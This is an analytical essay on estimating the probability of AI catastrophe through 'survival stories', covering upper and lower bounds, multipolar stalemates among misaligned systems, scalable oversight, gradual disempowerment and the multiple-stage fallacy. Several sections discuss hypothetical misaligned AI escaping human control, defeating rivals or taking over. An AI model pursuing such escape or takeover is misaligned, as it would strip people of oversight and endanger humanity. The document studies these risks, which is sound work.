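The last term is zero if every story is sufficient, and the middle term is zero if the list is exhaustive. Suppose the alignment fan, whose P(F) is 21.6%, thinks humanity survives in some unlisted way in 4% of futures. If every story is sufficient, P(D) is 17.6%. But if there is also a 6% chance that a listed story comes true and catastrophe happens anyway, P(D) is 23.6%, which is above the supposed upper bound of 21.6%.

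Dung's 2024 argument shows that describing survival instead of destruction isn't enough to produce an upper bound. Cappelen and colleagues remark that negating any of its premises gives a survival story. Negating the third, for instance, gives the story that nobody builds a misaligned version of the dangerous AI. The five stories are exhaustive, because the premises together entail catastrophe, so humanity can avoid it only if at least one premise is false. But they aren't all sufficient for survival, since people could deliberately build AI that does what they want and use it to disempower everyone else. All five stories fail exactly when all five premises are true, so F is the same event as A, and its probability is still a lower bound on P(D).

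Whether the four stories of Cappelen and colleagues are sufficient to rule out doom depends partly on how doom is defined. Svarc takes "AI destroys humanity" to mean that people develop extremely powerful AI and that this causes one of the three outcomes they count as doom. Either plateau rules out doom on that definition, but might not on a wider one. For example, Cappelen and colleagues mention that a race to develop AI could lead to nuclear war between the United States and China before anyone builds a powerful system.

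Exhaustiveness is harder to achieve. The list starts from a complete division, in which either AI never becomes extremely powerful, or it does and humanity survives, or it does and humanity is destroyed. But each of the four stories also gives a reason for survival, so the list leaves out survival for any other reason. For example, progress could stop because a war destroyed the world's chip factories and nobody ever rebuilt them, which is neither a scientific barrier nor a ban. Extremely powerful AI could also spare humanity for some reason other than its own goals or human supervision.

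Survival stories also can't cover futures in which something other than AI destroys humanity. If an engineered pandemic unrelated to AI wiped out humanity next year, none of the four stories would have come true. P(F) therefore includes the probability of such disasters, which Cappelen and colleagues suggest subtracting. Without that subtraction, P(F) is still an upper bound on the probability of AI catastrophe, but a looser one.

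### The authors' concession

Cappelen and colleagues had little reason to insist that their survival stories were exhaustive when they conceded "in principle" that their model gives an upper bound. They had called the stories "the four main paths" to survival in their original paper. In the reply, they described them as a useful way of dividing up possible futures, which later work might refine or add to, and they were happy to include multipolar outcomes as a fifth story.

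They used an analogy to explain why they still thought the bound was close to the true probability. Suppose a host wants to estimate the chance that a friend will come to a party. The host lists the obvious reasons the friend might stay away, such as illness, a better party or a cancelled babysitter, and estimates the chance of each. The friend might stay away for some other reason, so the result is only an upper bound on the chance of attendance. In practice it is a fairly good estimate, because it would be odd for the reason not to be on the list.

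The analogy has the right structure, since attendance corresponds to doom and reasons for staying away correspond to survival stories. But the host knows which reasons are common because people have skipped many parties. Nobody has seen a civilisation live through the arrival of extremely powerful AI, so it is much harder to know whether the four stories cover most of the ways to survive it.

The concession matters most for the claim that the probability of doom, P(D), is at least 5%. An upper bound of 6.25% is compatible with a true probability of 1%. For the moderate optimist, whose upper bound is 6.25%, P(D) reaches 5% only if humanity is destroyed in at least 80% of the futures in which all four stories fail. For the pessimist, whose upper bound is 65.61%, the required share is only about 8%. So people who already doubt all four stories can accept the 5% claim even if they think the list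 has large gaps, whereas people with moderate views can accept it only if they think the list is nearly complete.

Treating the product as an upper bound also changes what an optimist has to defend. Under the original calculation, someone who put P(D) at 1% had to be very confident that one of the four stories would come true. Now the same person can give each story a 50% chance, provided they think humanity would survive in 84% of the futures in which all four fail. To meet the original paper's standard, they still need to explain specifically how humanity would survive in those futures.

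An upper bound is better evidence that a risk is low than that it is high. If the strong optimist's 90% figures were justified and each story were sufficient for survival, P(D) would be at most 0.01%, and any further ways of surviving would only lower it. The pessimist's figures leave P(D) anywhere from zero to 65.61%. Cappelen and colleagues rejected the strong optimist's figures because of the challenges facing each story. If they are right, nobody can use the model to show that the risk is negligible, but it doesn't follow that the risk is large.

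New evidence can change these probabilities. In 2026, AI capabilities continued to rise quickly, which makes a technical plateau less likely. Some leading AI laboratories also paused part of their training over safety concerns, and some of their leaders called for slower progress. That is modest evidence for a cultural plateau, although a temporary, voluntary pause is very different from a worldwide ban lasting thousands of years. If the cultural plateau fan responds by lowering technical plateau from 5% to 2% and raising cultural plateau from 30% to 35%, P(F) falls from 47.88% to about 45.9%. Someone less impressed by the pauses might leave cultural plateau at 30%, which would raise P(F) to about 49.4%. Either figure is still an upper bound on P(D) for the person who holds it, as long as each of the four stories would rule out catastrophe.

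## Survival stories left off the list

Dung's main example of a missing survival story is the multipolar scenario. It is hardest to fit into the original list when most or all of the superhuman AI systems are misaligned but none takes over, because the others would stop it.

### Misaligned systems in stalemate

Cappelen and colleagues did mention this possibility in their original paper. Their discussion of oversight ends with some awkward cases, including one in which misaligned AI agents fail to destroy humanity because they are "locked in stable conflict with ...". They call this a limit case of oversight and say it faces the same problem of equilibrium fluctuation, in which safety sometimes falls behind new capabilities.

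Dung replied that this is at best an odd case of oversight, because people aren't the ones detecting and disabling the dangerous systems. In his version, some of the misaligned systems have completely escaped the control of humans and other AI systems. Catastrophe is prevented only because there are many systems of similar power that don't coordinate much, so no single one can cause it. He suggests that similar reasons explain why no human has caused an existential catastrophe. No individual is capable of it, and a large group that wanted to kill or permanently suppress everyone else would struggle to coordinate. He thinks that in the ideal case, humanity might be as safe as if AI had never become extremely powerful.

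He is right that much of the case against oversight doesn't apply to this scenario. That case relies heavily on problems such as fallible supervisors and faulty shutdown switches, and a stalemate doesn't depend on either. But the argument from fluctuation still has some force, because a new capability could put one system ahead of its rivals for long enough to defeat them. The time horizon matters too. A stalemate with a 1% chance of collapsing each century has about a 74% chance of lasting 3,000 years, but at 10% a century that falls to about 4%.

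The comparison with human beings is also imperfect. People who stop one another from seizing the world are protecting themselves. In Dung's scenario, the AI systems in the stalemate are protecting themselves, and humans are bystanders. A misaligned system has a reason to stop a rival from taking over, but much less reason to stop it from using up resources that people need if that gives the rival no advantage.

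Whether the stalemate counts as survival depends on how people live under it. If the rival systems ran everything and people could no longer make meaningful choices, the outcome would count as doom under both Cappelen and colleagues' definition and Dung's own 2024 definition.

### The fifth story the authors accepted

In the fifth story that Cappelen and colleagues agreed to add, aligned AI systems restrain misaligned ones. They linked it to scalable oversight, a line of research on how weaker AI systems can control stronger ones. In this approach, developers use each capable, aligned system to test the safety of more capable ones. Cappelen and colleagues suggested judging its prospects by the track record of existing techniques.

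In Dung's hardest case, there are no aligned systems. This matters for the calculation because an estimator has to judge the fifth story assuming that alignment has failed. That failure could mean only that some dangerous systems are misaligned, in which case there may still be aligned ones to restrain them. But if every powerful system is misaligned, the fifth story is impossible, although Dung's stalemate could still happen.

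Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds*, a commentary on the same paper, raises a similar problem for oversight itself. The best tools for controlling powerful AI will probably be AI systems, and those tools work only if they are aligned. Suppose someone gives each of the four listed stories a 50% chance, but half of the chance for oversight comes from methods that need aligned AI. Once alignment has failed, oversight has only a 25% chance, and P(F) rises from 6.25% to

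0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 9.375%.

Grossi calls this an increase of roughly 33%, but it is 50%. The adjustment to the estimate is needed only if the original 50% estimate ignored the failure of alignment, because an estimator who had properly assumed that failure would already have allowed for it.

The reply also discusses whether many superintelligent systems would be safer for humanity than one. Its simple model resembles one in an earlier draft by Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in which each new system has a 10% chance of being aligned. If one system takes over, humanity has a 10% chance of survival. If many systems coexist, about 10% of them will be aligned. In the reply's version, the systems bargain instead of fighting, so the aligned ones get a share of resources proportional to their numbers, and humanity survives on that share. With the draft's figure, a cautious person would prefer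 a guaranteed tenth of the resources to a 10% chance of having them all.

Cappelen and colleagues then give three complications that weaken the case for multipolarity:

- The systems might fight instead of bargaining.
- Misaligned systems might find it fairly easy to destroy humanity even with aligned ones present.
- Making a system aligned might make it less capable (an "alignment tax"), which would leave the aligned systems in a weaker bargaining position.

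Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein had also warned that humanity could be a "civilian casualty" of war between AI systems, but they suggested that people might keep some influence by joining coalitions, as small states do. In their draft, they tentatively judged multipolar outcomes safer. The later reply, which Goldstein also co-wrote, describes the comparison as difficult to assess.

Conflict affects survival and resources differently in this model, and only survival matters for estimating P(D). If any war between the systems would destroy humanity, then humanity's chance of survival is the chance that the systems keep the peace, so many systems are safer than one if the chance of peace is above 10%. But humanity's expected share of resources is only a tenth of the chance of peace, which is below the single-system figure of 10% unless peace is certain.

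The guaranteed tenth also requires each system's alignment to be largely independent of the others'. If every developer used the same flawed training method, all the systems might be misaligned. Humanity would then have no aligned systems to bargain for it, and its survival would depend on something like Dung's stalemate.

None of this helps if a single system takes over first. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model a race in which the first powerful system attacks its rival as soon as it can. It becomes the only powerful system if it can prepare an attack in less time than its head start plus the time its rival needs to prepare a defence. In one of their examples, someone expects a head start of months and expects attacks and defences to take days each to prepare, which implies at least a 92% chance of a single dominant system. If the same odds held after all four listed stories had failed, multipolar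 survival would have at most an 8% chance in that example.

*AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (Millidge, 2026) argues that a multipolar outcome is more likely, citing narrow gaps between competitors, physical limits on scaling hardware, and returns to intelligence that grow less than proportionally. Someone who agrees could assign multipolar survival a much higher probability, but would still have to judge whether humans would survive among the competing systems.

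### Definitions and numbers

The original paper mentions several other ways of surviving that don't fit neatly under alignment or oversight. God, aliens or whoever runs our simulation might intervene. Extremely powerful AI might go wrong every time it tries to destroy humanity. Or people might upload their minds and merge with AI.

Cappelen and colleagues class outside intervention, however unlikely, as a special case of oversight, but admit that their main challenges to oversight may not apply to it. They note that to survive by luck, humanity would have to be lucky repeatedly. Even if each attempt to destroy humanity had a 90% chance of failing, the chance that 20 independent attempts would all fail would be only about 12%. They say that merging with AI could be a special case of alignment, but whether it counts as survival is debatable. They quote Richard Posner's remark that we think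 of early hominids as having gone extinct, "rather than as having become us".

Filing such cases under one of the four stories doesn't help, as Dung pointed out, unless the estimator also takes them into account when choosing the number. Suppose that a moderate optimist gives oversight a 50% chance after thinking only about human monitoring and shutdown switches. Someone then points out that the definition is supposed to include stalemates between AI systems. If a stalemate has a 30% chance of saving humanity when monitoring has failed, the chance for the broader version of oversight is

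50% + (50% × 30%) = 65%.

The product of the four failures then falls from 6.25% to 4.375%. Leaving oversight at 50% and adding a fifth story with a 30% chance gives the same result. It is a mistake to broaden the definition of oversight without changing its probability. The authors come close to this when they reply that the stories capture most of the main ways to survive, especially if oversight is "understood expansively". They don't revise the figure for oversight or put a probability on the fifth story.

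### An entry for everything else

Dung objected that nobody can estimate the probability of a catch-all story, and Grossi shows that an estimate made from ignorance depends on how the catch-all is divided. If the four listed stories and the catch-all each get a 50% chance, the product is 3.125%. If the catch-all is instead split into four stories that each get 50%, the product is 0.39%, an eighth as large, although the estimator is equally ignorant in both cases. The chance that something in the catch-all saves humanity also rises, from 50% to almost 94%.

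He doubts that better information will be available in advance, because people have often failed to foresee how a technology would be used. The steam engine was first used mainly to pump water out of mines. Bell Laboratories at first declined to apply for a patent on the laser because it saw no use for lasers in telephones. The unknown stories might also affect one another, so that if some fail, others are more likely to fail.

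Grossi concludes that we probably can't give P(D) a number or even a range, only a value that depends on what we assume about the catch-all. This is right about point estimates but too strong about ranges. Anyone who accepts the figures for the listed stories and thinks that each story would guarantee survival can still use P(F) as an upper bound on P(D). The catch-all only prevents them from getting a lower bound above zero from the same figures.

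### The size of the error

Let q be the probability that humanity survives in some unlisted way, given that every listed story has failed. This is the catch-all's chance of success, so if each listed story guarantees survival,

P(D) = P(F) × P(D | F) = P(F) × (1 − q).

If q is 20%, the true figure is 80% of the estimate. If q is 50%, the estimate is twice as high as it should be. For four of the imaginary people in the original paper, the correction works out as follows:

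| | P(F) | P(D) if q is 20% | P(D) if q is 50% | Largest q that keeps P(D) at 5% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate optimist | 6.25% | 5.0% | 3.1% | 20% |
| Alignment fan | 21.6% | 17.3% | 10.8% | 76.9% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 47.88% | 38.3% | 23.9% | 89.6% |
| Pessimist | 65.61% | 52.5% | 32.8% | 92.4% |

Several unlikely stories can add up to a substantial q. Suppose an estimator has overlooked three, and each has a 7.5% chance of saving humanity when everything before it has failed. The chance that all three fail is 0.925³, or about 79%, so q is about 21%. This would lower the moderate optimist's estimate from 6.25% to just below 5%.

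On the other hand, q applies only to futures in which extremely powerful AI exists, its goals don't stop it from destroying humanity, and people can't reliably detect and disable it. Someone might think that rivalry between AI systems would help protect humanity in 30% of all futures, but in only 10% of these. Many of the futures in the 30% might have aligned systems on humanity's side, which would mean that a listed story had already succeeded.

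### Why a good list can still give a bad estimate

The party analogy of Cappelen and colleagues, applied to AI, implies that if humanity survives, it will almost certainly be through one of the listed stories. But Dung thinks the missing stories might have significant probability.

But even if the authors are right that the list covers almost every future in which humanity survives, the estimate of P(D) could be much too high, because the size of the error depends on q rather than on the share of surviving futures that the list misses. For the moderate optimist, humanity survives through a listed story in 93.75% of futures. If q is 50%, it survives through an unlisted story in half of the remaining 6.25%, or 3.125%. The list then covers about 97% of the futures in which humanity survives, yet the estimate of P(D) is 6.25%, twice the true value.

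The same thing could happen to the host. If the friend comes to most parties, a 3% chance of an unlisted reason for staying away barely changes the estimate of attendance. But if the listed reasons leave only a 6% chance that the friend comes, and the unlisted reason removes half of that chance, the estimate is twice as high as it should be.

A nearly complete list is therefore much more useful for a pessimist than for an optimist. Suppose the listed stories cover at least 95% of the futures in which humanity survives. The pessimist's P(D) must then be between about 63.8% and 65.6%, but the moderate optimist's could be from about 1.3% to 6.25%. How much the party analogy reassures us depends on how high the estimate already is.

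### The claim of "at least 5%"

The original paper concludes that the probability of doom is "at least 5%", which is in the range where the correction matters most. The moderate optimist's estimate of 6.25% supports that conclusion only if q is at most 20%.

The paper's other calculation multiplies a 20% chance of extremely powerful AI by a 25% chance that alignment and oversight both fail. The result is exactly 5%, so any q above zero brings P(D) below 5%, and a q of 20% brings it to 4%.

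This makes the optimist's position easier to hold. To keep P(D) below 5%, the optimist previously had to give alignment and oversight together more than a 75% chance of success. That threshold falls to 68.75% if q is 20%, and to 50% if q is 50%.

"AI Survival Stories" says there is no obvious reason why adding other survival stories would vindicate the strong optimist, who puts the risk at 0.01%. That is right, because the moderate optimist would need a 99.84% chance that an unlisted story holds if all the listed ones fail to get from 6.25% down to 0.01%. But many less extreme positions also put the risk below 5%, and a chance of 50% or 80% would be enough for those.

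To defend the 5% figure with this model, Cappelen and colleagues would need to raise P(F) or argue that q is small. Grossi's adjustment to oversight raises P(F) to 9.375%, which keeps P(D) above 5% until q reaches about 47%. To argue that q is small, they would have to explain why humanity is unlikely to survive once all four stories have failed, which depends partly on how destruction happens. Cappelen and colleagues also point out that their estimates fit well with AI industry surveys about extinction risk. Those surveys may be some evidence for the figure, but they don't show that it follows from the four survival stories.

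## Survival stories that do not guarantee survival

P(F) is guaranteed to be an upper bound on P(D) only if humanity survives whenever one of the listed survival stories comes true. Omitting a story from the list doesn't undermine the bound, because it can only make P(F) too high.

Dung calls a scenario a survival story only if AI doom doesn't occur in it, so survival stories guarantee survival by definition. However, someone estimating the chance of a technical plateau is likely to ask whether scientific progress will stall, and humanity might not survive even if it does. In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, Vredenburgh objected that a technical plateau doesn't rule out a later catastrophe if the risk from AI builds up gradually across society.

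### Decisive and accumulative risks

Her objection relies on a distinction that Kasirzadeh drew in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). A decisive risk comes from an abrupt, large-scale event that causes human extinction or an unrecoverable loss of humanity's potential. The usual example is a superintelligent AI that takes over the world's resources to make paperclips. An accumulative risk comes from smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

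Kasirzadeh illustrates the second kind with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake media have made rational public debate almost impossible, and the world economy has split into rival blocs. An AI-driven cyberattack then shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash and riots break out. A healthier society might have recovered from the blackouts, but years of disinformation make it harder to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

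Vredenburgh compares this to a financial crisis, which can happen without any single powerful bank causing it. Over decades of deregulation, banks held less and less cash in reserve. A bank that ran short could borrow from others, so the system kept absorbing shocks until reserves fell below a tipping point.

The comparison also gives reason to doubt that an accident would trigger a cultural plateau, because a society that absorbs every small shock may get no clear warning before it reaches the tipping point. Vredenburgh therefore suggests monitoring the resilience of whole systems, much as central banks do with stress tests. She also doubts that a general policy of precaution would produce a ban. Each new AI system adds very little risk, so a regulator who judges systems one at a time may never find a reason to impose one.

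Cappelen and colleagues agree that this is a political problem, but they think an ideal regulator could avoid it. This year's AI development makes next year's more likely, and a regulator should count that indirect risk too. At some point the accumulated risk would cross any reasonable threshold, even if nobody could say exactly when.

One objection to Kasirzadeh's scenario is that past civilisations have collapsed without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites the spread of COVID-19 and its economic effects. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread worldwide, but not that the damage would be permanent, since the world economy recovered. Whether the damage lasts matters a great deal for P(D). A lasting collapse of modern civilisation might count as an existential catastrophe for Kasirzadeh, but Cappelen and colleagues would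 count it as survival if the population stayed large and people could still make meaningful choices.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slow catastrophe involving more capable AI. Its starting point is that economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well. They do so partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP.

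If AI replaces most human work, workers lose the income that gave them power as consumers. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits also has less reason to represent its citizens, as already happens in some states that live on oil revenue. Companies that keep people in charge lose out to competitors that don't.

Each of these systems can also make the others worse. Companies can use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion. Even a sensible remedy can shift the problem to another system. If the state redistributes the wealth AI creates, for example, people come to depend on a state that no longer needs them.

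In the milder outcome, people stay rich but lose most of their influence over the economy. Cappelen and colleagues might class this as a mere loss of control, and so as survival. In the extreme outcome, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people can't meet their basic needs, which would be doom on almost any definition.

Nobody has to plan any of this, and Kulveit and colleagues say it could happen even if each AI system follows the goals it was given. Their argument therefore weakens the alignment and oversight stories more than the technical plateau story, since AI that can replace people in almost every role hasn't plateaued in the sense that story requires. No system in this scenario aims to destroy humanity, so overseers would have no such system to detect and disable.

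By definition, both stories require that AI doesn't destroy humanity, so neither can be true in a future where it does. But an estimator may ask only whether researchers can make AI systems do what their designers want, or whether monitors can catch rogue systems. These conditions are easier to meet, so that estimator will overestimate the chance that humanity survives in either of these ways.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) lists gradual loss of control as a separate type of risk. It suggests that much of the protection would have to come from managing how society integrates AI and making sure that people can meet their needs. Such measures could be a way of surviving that none of the four stories describes.

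Neither Kasirzadeh nor Kulveit and colleagues put a probability on their scenarios. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) thinks both are unlikely to unfold as described, because they include feedback that worsens the risks but none that limits them. He expects people to notice what is happening, organise and resist.

This is a fair reason to lower the probability, though he overstates how much the scenarios leave out. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries and asks when corrective feedback would stop working. Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would coordinate to stop the process, and argue that AI could make coordination harder by helping governments predict and suppress protest.

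Resistance might also lead to a ban, which would be a cultural plateau. In another commentary on the survival stories, Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred thought that unrest over rapid automation could lead to such a ban. Cappelen and colleagues doubted this in their reply, because the Luddites failed to stop textile machinery in England and unrest in Europe might not affect AI policy in the United States or China. They did find one small success in New Jersey, which still forbids drivers from pumping their own petrol under a law inspired by worries about automation.

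### Redefining the plateau

Cappelen and colleagues answer Vredenburgh's main objection by appealing to their definition of a technical plateau. They say that if relatively weak AI drove humanity to extinction over several hundred years, this wouldn't be a technical plateau, because the AI would have been powerful enough to cause extinction. They add that slow and sudden risks can combine, since AI systems might accumulate power gradually and then destroy humanity all at once.

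The reply fits their original paper, which defined extremely powerful AI as AI with the capabilities needed to threaten humanity's survival. It also makes the technical plateau sufficient for survival, at least with respect to slow extinction. But AI is less likely to plateau at that lower level, so the estimate has to change with the definition.

Suppose the moderate optimist gave the technical plateau a 50% chance after imagining a barrier that stops AI before it can seize power. In 20 out of every 100 futures, this barrier leaves AI strong enough to ruin society slowly. Those futures no longer count as technical plateaus, so the chance of a plateau falls from 50% to 30%.

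Suppose that, of the other 20 futures, a ban saves humanity in 5, new institutions such as stress tests and income support save it in 11, and humanity is destroyed in 4. The ban counts as a cultural plateau, but the new institutions aren't on the list of survival stories. P(F) therefore rises by 15 points, from 6.25% to 21.25%, because it includes those 11 futures as well as the 4 in which humanity is destroyed.

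If every future in the original 6.25% ends in doom, P(D) is 10.25% under either definition. P(F) is below that figure under the looser definition and more than twice as high under the stricter one. The stricter definition of the plateau makes P(F) an upper bound on P(D) again, but a loose one, because the new institutions are a survival story that P(F) leaves out.

Adopting the stricter definition of a plateau while leaving the estimate at 50% would make P(F) too low. Broadening the definition of oversight without changing its probability caused the opposite error.

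The stricter definition also makes a plateau harder to recognise. In their original paper, Cappelen and colleagues wrote that if a strong technical plateau occurs, safety research should focus on "less dramatic risks", such as misinformation and enfeeblement. Those are among the harms that could accumulate into a catastrophe. If AI progress stopped tomorrow, nobody would know whether the existing systems were safe or would ruin society over the next few centuries.

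A ban raises the same difficulty. The mildest version Cappelen and colleagues discuss would allow fairly powerful AI but forbid research into anything stronger. More radical versions would outlaw machine learning, or even programming languages. The mildest ban is presumably the easiest to pass, but it would leave the most AI in use.

A nuclear war between the United States and China over AI, before anyone has built a powerful system, is a harder case. Cappelen and colleagues leave it out, because their aim was to describe how humanity survives AI, not every way in which it might fail to survive. How such a war affects the calculation depends on what science would have allowed:

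- **Powerful AI was possible.** War stopped its development before scientific barriers or a ban could. None of the four stories came true, so P(F) already includes this future.
- **Powerful AI was impossible.** The two countries fought over a technology that neither could have built. The technical plateau was real, but it didn't save anyone.

The second case is a counterexample to the upper bound if the war counts as a catastrophe caused by AI. Under Svarc's definition the war doesn't count, because someone must have actually developed extremely powerful AI.

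### Errors in both directions

An estimate based on survival stories can therefore be wrong in two ways, and the correction from P(F) to P(D) allows for both:

P(D) = P(F) − P(F and not D) + P(D and not F).

P(D), the probability of doom, and P(F), the probability that every listed survival story fails, both include the futures in which every story fails and doom follows. P(F) also includes futures in which every story fails but doom does not follow, and P(D) also includes futures in which doom occurs even though at least one story holds. P(F) is therefore an upper bound on P(D) exactly when the second of these additions is no more probable than the first.

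To put numbers on this, let q again be the chance that humanity escapes doom if every listed story fails, and let r be the chance of doom if at least one listed story comes true. Then

P(D) = P(F) × (1 − q) + (1 − P(F)) × r.

The moderate optimist's estimate is 6.25%. If q is 40%, unlisted ways of surviving reduce this to 3.75%. If r is 5%, the 93.75% of futures in which at least one listed story comes true add 4.69%. P(D) is then about 8.44%, which is higher than the supposed upper bound of 6.25%.

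The pessimist's 65.61% is still an upper bound after the same correction. It falls to about 39.4%, and doom that happens despite a listed story adds only 1.7 points, for a total of about 41.1%.

The table applies the same values of q and r to all five imaginary people in the original paper. Its last column shows how large r has to be, with q still at 40%, for P(D) to exceed P(F).

| | P(F) | P(D) if q is 40% and r is 5% | Bound fails if r is above |
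|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 0.01% | 5.0% | 0.004% |
| Moderate optimist | 6.25% | 8.4% | 2.7% |
| Alignment fan | 21.6% | 16.9% | 11.0% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 47.88% | 31.3% | 36.7% |
| Pessimist | 65.61% | 41.1% | 76.3% |

### Why low estimates are fragile

A low P(F) means the estimator expects a listed story to come true in nearly every future. Even a small chance of doom in those futures, r, can then be large compared with P(F). For the strong optimist, an r of 5% makes P(D) about 500 times as high as P(F). For the pessimist, r applies to only about a third of futures, and the extra doom adds little to an already high P(F).

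This makes upper bounds less useful for showing that a risk is small, which looked like their best use. The strong optimist can claim that P(D) is at most 0.01% only if they are almost certain that plateaus, alignment and oversight each guarantee survival. A reader could accept all four of the strong optimist's 90% figures for how likely these stories are to come true and still think that P(D) is 5%.

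The value of r depends on which story comes true. For the moderate optimist, a technical plateau occurs in 50% of futures. A ban comes next with 25%, then alignment with 12.5% and oversight with 6.25%. If the chances of doom despite these stories are 6%, 4%, 4% and 3%, the total is

3% + 1% + 0.5% + 0.19% = 4.69%,

which is the same as applying an r of 5% across the board. Most of it comes from the technical plateau, simply because the moderate optimist relies on that story more than on the others. Vredenburgh's objection to this one story can therefore be enough to undermine the bound. If doom followed 5% of technical plateaus and the other stories were perfectly safe, the extra 2.5 points would exactly cancel the reduction from unlisted ways of surviving, and P(D) would be 6.25% again.

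The long time horizon makes a small r harder to defend. For the moderate optimist's bound to hold when q is 40%, r can be at most 2.7%. If the risk is constant over 3,000 years, that means an annual risk below about 1 in 111,000. Cappelen and colleagues argue against oversight on the grounds that small risks accumulate, and this reasoning applies equally to a society that lives with moderately powerful AI for thousands of years. The annual risk might fall as people learned to manage AI, as Jedlička's emphasis on social resistance suggests, but the strong optimist would need it to be tiny from the beginning.

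An estimator can get a safe upper bound by adding their probability of doom despite a listed story to P(F). For the moderate optimist, that gives 6.25% + 4.69% = 10.94%, which is above the P(D) of 8.44%. Adding the two is equivalent to following Dung's definition strictly and counting a plateau as a survival story only if humanity also survives it. However, the estimator then has to think about how catastrophe could happen under each story, which survival stories were supposed to make unnecessary.

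### Survival stories made from premises

A survival story may also fail to guarantee survival because it shows only that one argument for doom fails, not that humanity survives. The stories made by negating the premises of Dung's 2024 argument have this problem. Stories can also have it on Svarc's reading, where a survival story is any claim incompatible with the two premises of the argument for doom taken together.

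Cappelen and colleagues' own two-premise argument illustrates the difference. Suppose someone gives a 40% chance to AI becoming extremely powerful and a 50% chance to its destroying humanity if it does. The probability that both premises are true is 20%. Negating the premises gives two survival stories:

- AI never becomes extremely powerful.
- AI becomes extremely powerful but doesn't destroy humanity.

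Both stories fail exactly when both premises are true, so P(F), the probability that both fail, is also 20%. Since the premises together entail doom, this is a lower bound on P(D), the probability of doom. It would also be an upper bound only if each story ruled out doom. The story in which powerful AI spares humanity rules out doom if only powerful AI might destroy humanity. The other story does not rule out doom if weaker AI can wear society down.

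Suppose that weaker AI destroys humanity in 5% of the futures without extremely powerful AI. Those futures have a probability of 60%, so this adds 3 percentage points to the original 20% and makes P(D) 23%. Someone who assumed that multiplying the probabilities that each survival story fails always gives an upper bound would wrongly conclude that P(D) is at most 20%. Svarc's definition doesn't count destruction by weaker AI, so on that definition P(D) is exactly 20%.

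The original paper's four narrower stories also fail whenever both premises are true, but they can all fail even when a premise is false. If humanity survives in a way the four stories don't cover in 4% of futures, the four-story P(F) is 24%, just above the P(D) of 23%. If weaker AI destroyed humanity in 10% of the futures without powerful AI, instead of 5%, P(D) would be 26% and P(F) would no longer be an upper bound. The premises guarantee only that P(F) and P(D) are both at least 20%, not which is higher.

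Carlsmith's six premises could easily lead someone to mistake a lower bound for an upper one. Negating each premise gives an apparent survival story, such as a world with no strong incentives to build dangerous AI. All six stories fail only if all six premises hold, and Carlsmith put the chance of that at 5.1%. Someone using the survival-story method would take this figure as an upper bound. But humanity might not survive even without strong incentives to build dangerous AI. Carlsmith added a percentage point or two for such exceptions, which puts his estimate for this type of catastrophe above 5.1%.

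## Errors in judging the listed probabilities

Even when every survival story guarantees survival, P(A) ≤ P(D) ≤ P(F) holds only if the probabilities are coherent, meaning they obey the rules of probability. People fill in these models with guesses, often made quickly and one stage at a time. The product of a person's guesses may be far from their considered probability, the one they would reach after thinking each stage through. Nobody knows the true frequency of AI catastrophe, so an estimate can be judged too high or too low only against that considered probability.

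### The multiple-stage fallacy

Soares suspected that Carlsmith's 5% was partly a product of the multiple-stage fallacy. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the fullest statement of this error in Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, using an election forecast as an example. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages and gave Trump at best a 50% chance of passing each one, which multiplies to 1.6%. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures then implied a 25% chance of the nomination, while prediction markets, where people bet on future events, put it at 75%.

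Trump's success doesn't show that 2% was too low, because unlikely things sometimes happen, and Arbital accepts that a low figure may have been reasonable in advance. The criticism is of the combined 25% for the last two stages. A candidate who has survived four difficult stages is probably stronger than anyone thought, so his chances in the last two should rise. If Silver had kept 50% for each of the first four stages but given the last two a combined 75%, his answer would have been about 4.7%, three times as high. Comparing his estimate with the markets in March is slightly unfair to him, since traders by then knew how Trump had won the earlier stages, not just that he had won them. According to Business Insider's *Nate Silver*, Silver later wrote that he and his colleagues had "basically got the Republican race wrong".

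Yudkowsky traces the fallacy to several habits. People judge a later stage as if the earlier ones hadn't happened. Those who try to account for the earlier stages still adjust too little, because imagining a surprise changes their beliefs less than seeing it would. People also treat every stage as necessary when some can be skipped. Trump won enough delegates before the convention, for example, so the sixth stage never took place. Finally, people prefer to assign middling probabilities, so a long enough list of stages makes almost anything look improbable, and someone who wants a low answer can get one by adding stages.

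Yudkowsky thinks that readers who have learned about overconfidence are especially vulnerable. The markets' 75% corresponded to roughly an 80% chance that Trump would win enough delegates and a 90% chance that he would then get through the convention. Without the markets to back them up, those figures would have sounded rash. Yudkowsky advises avoiding the method altogether and calls it "a doomed methodology".

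### In defence of breaking a question down

Yudkowsky's other example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics would work, meaning that people frozen after death could later be revived. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* that he had judged each step assuming the earlier ones had succeeded. For instance, he thought running a simulation of him was fairly unlikely to be too expensive, because a civilisation that had got that far would probably have cheap, powerful computers. He also saw only one realistic route to revival, so he thought it fair to treat each step as necessary. But he conceded that his first version had included so many "other" ways to fail that together they had a 75% chance of stopping the plan.

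Kaufman defended the method in general by noting that businesses often multiply the shares of potential customers who get through each step of a sale to estimate how many will buy. He said such estimates work much better than guessing the final share directly. However, a business can correct its figures by counting how many customers drop out at each step, which nobody can do for AI catastrophe.

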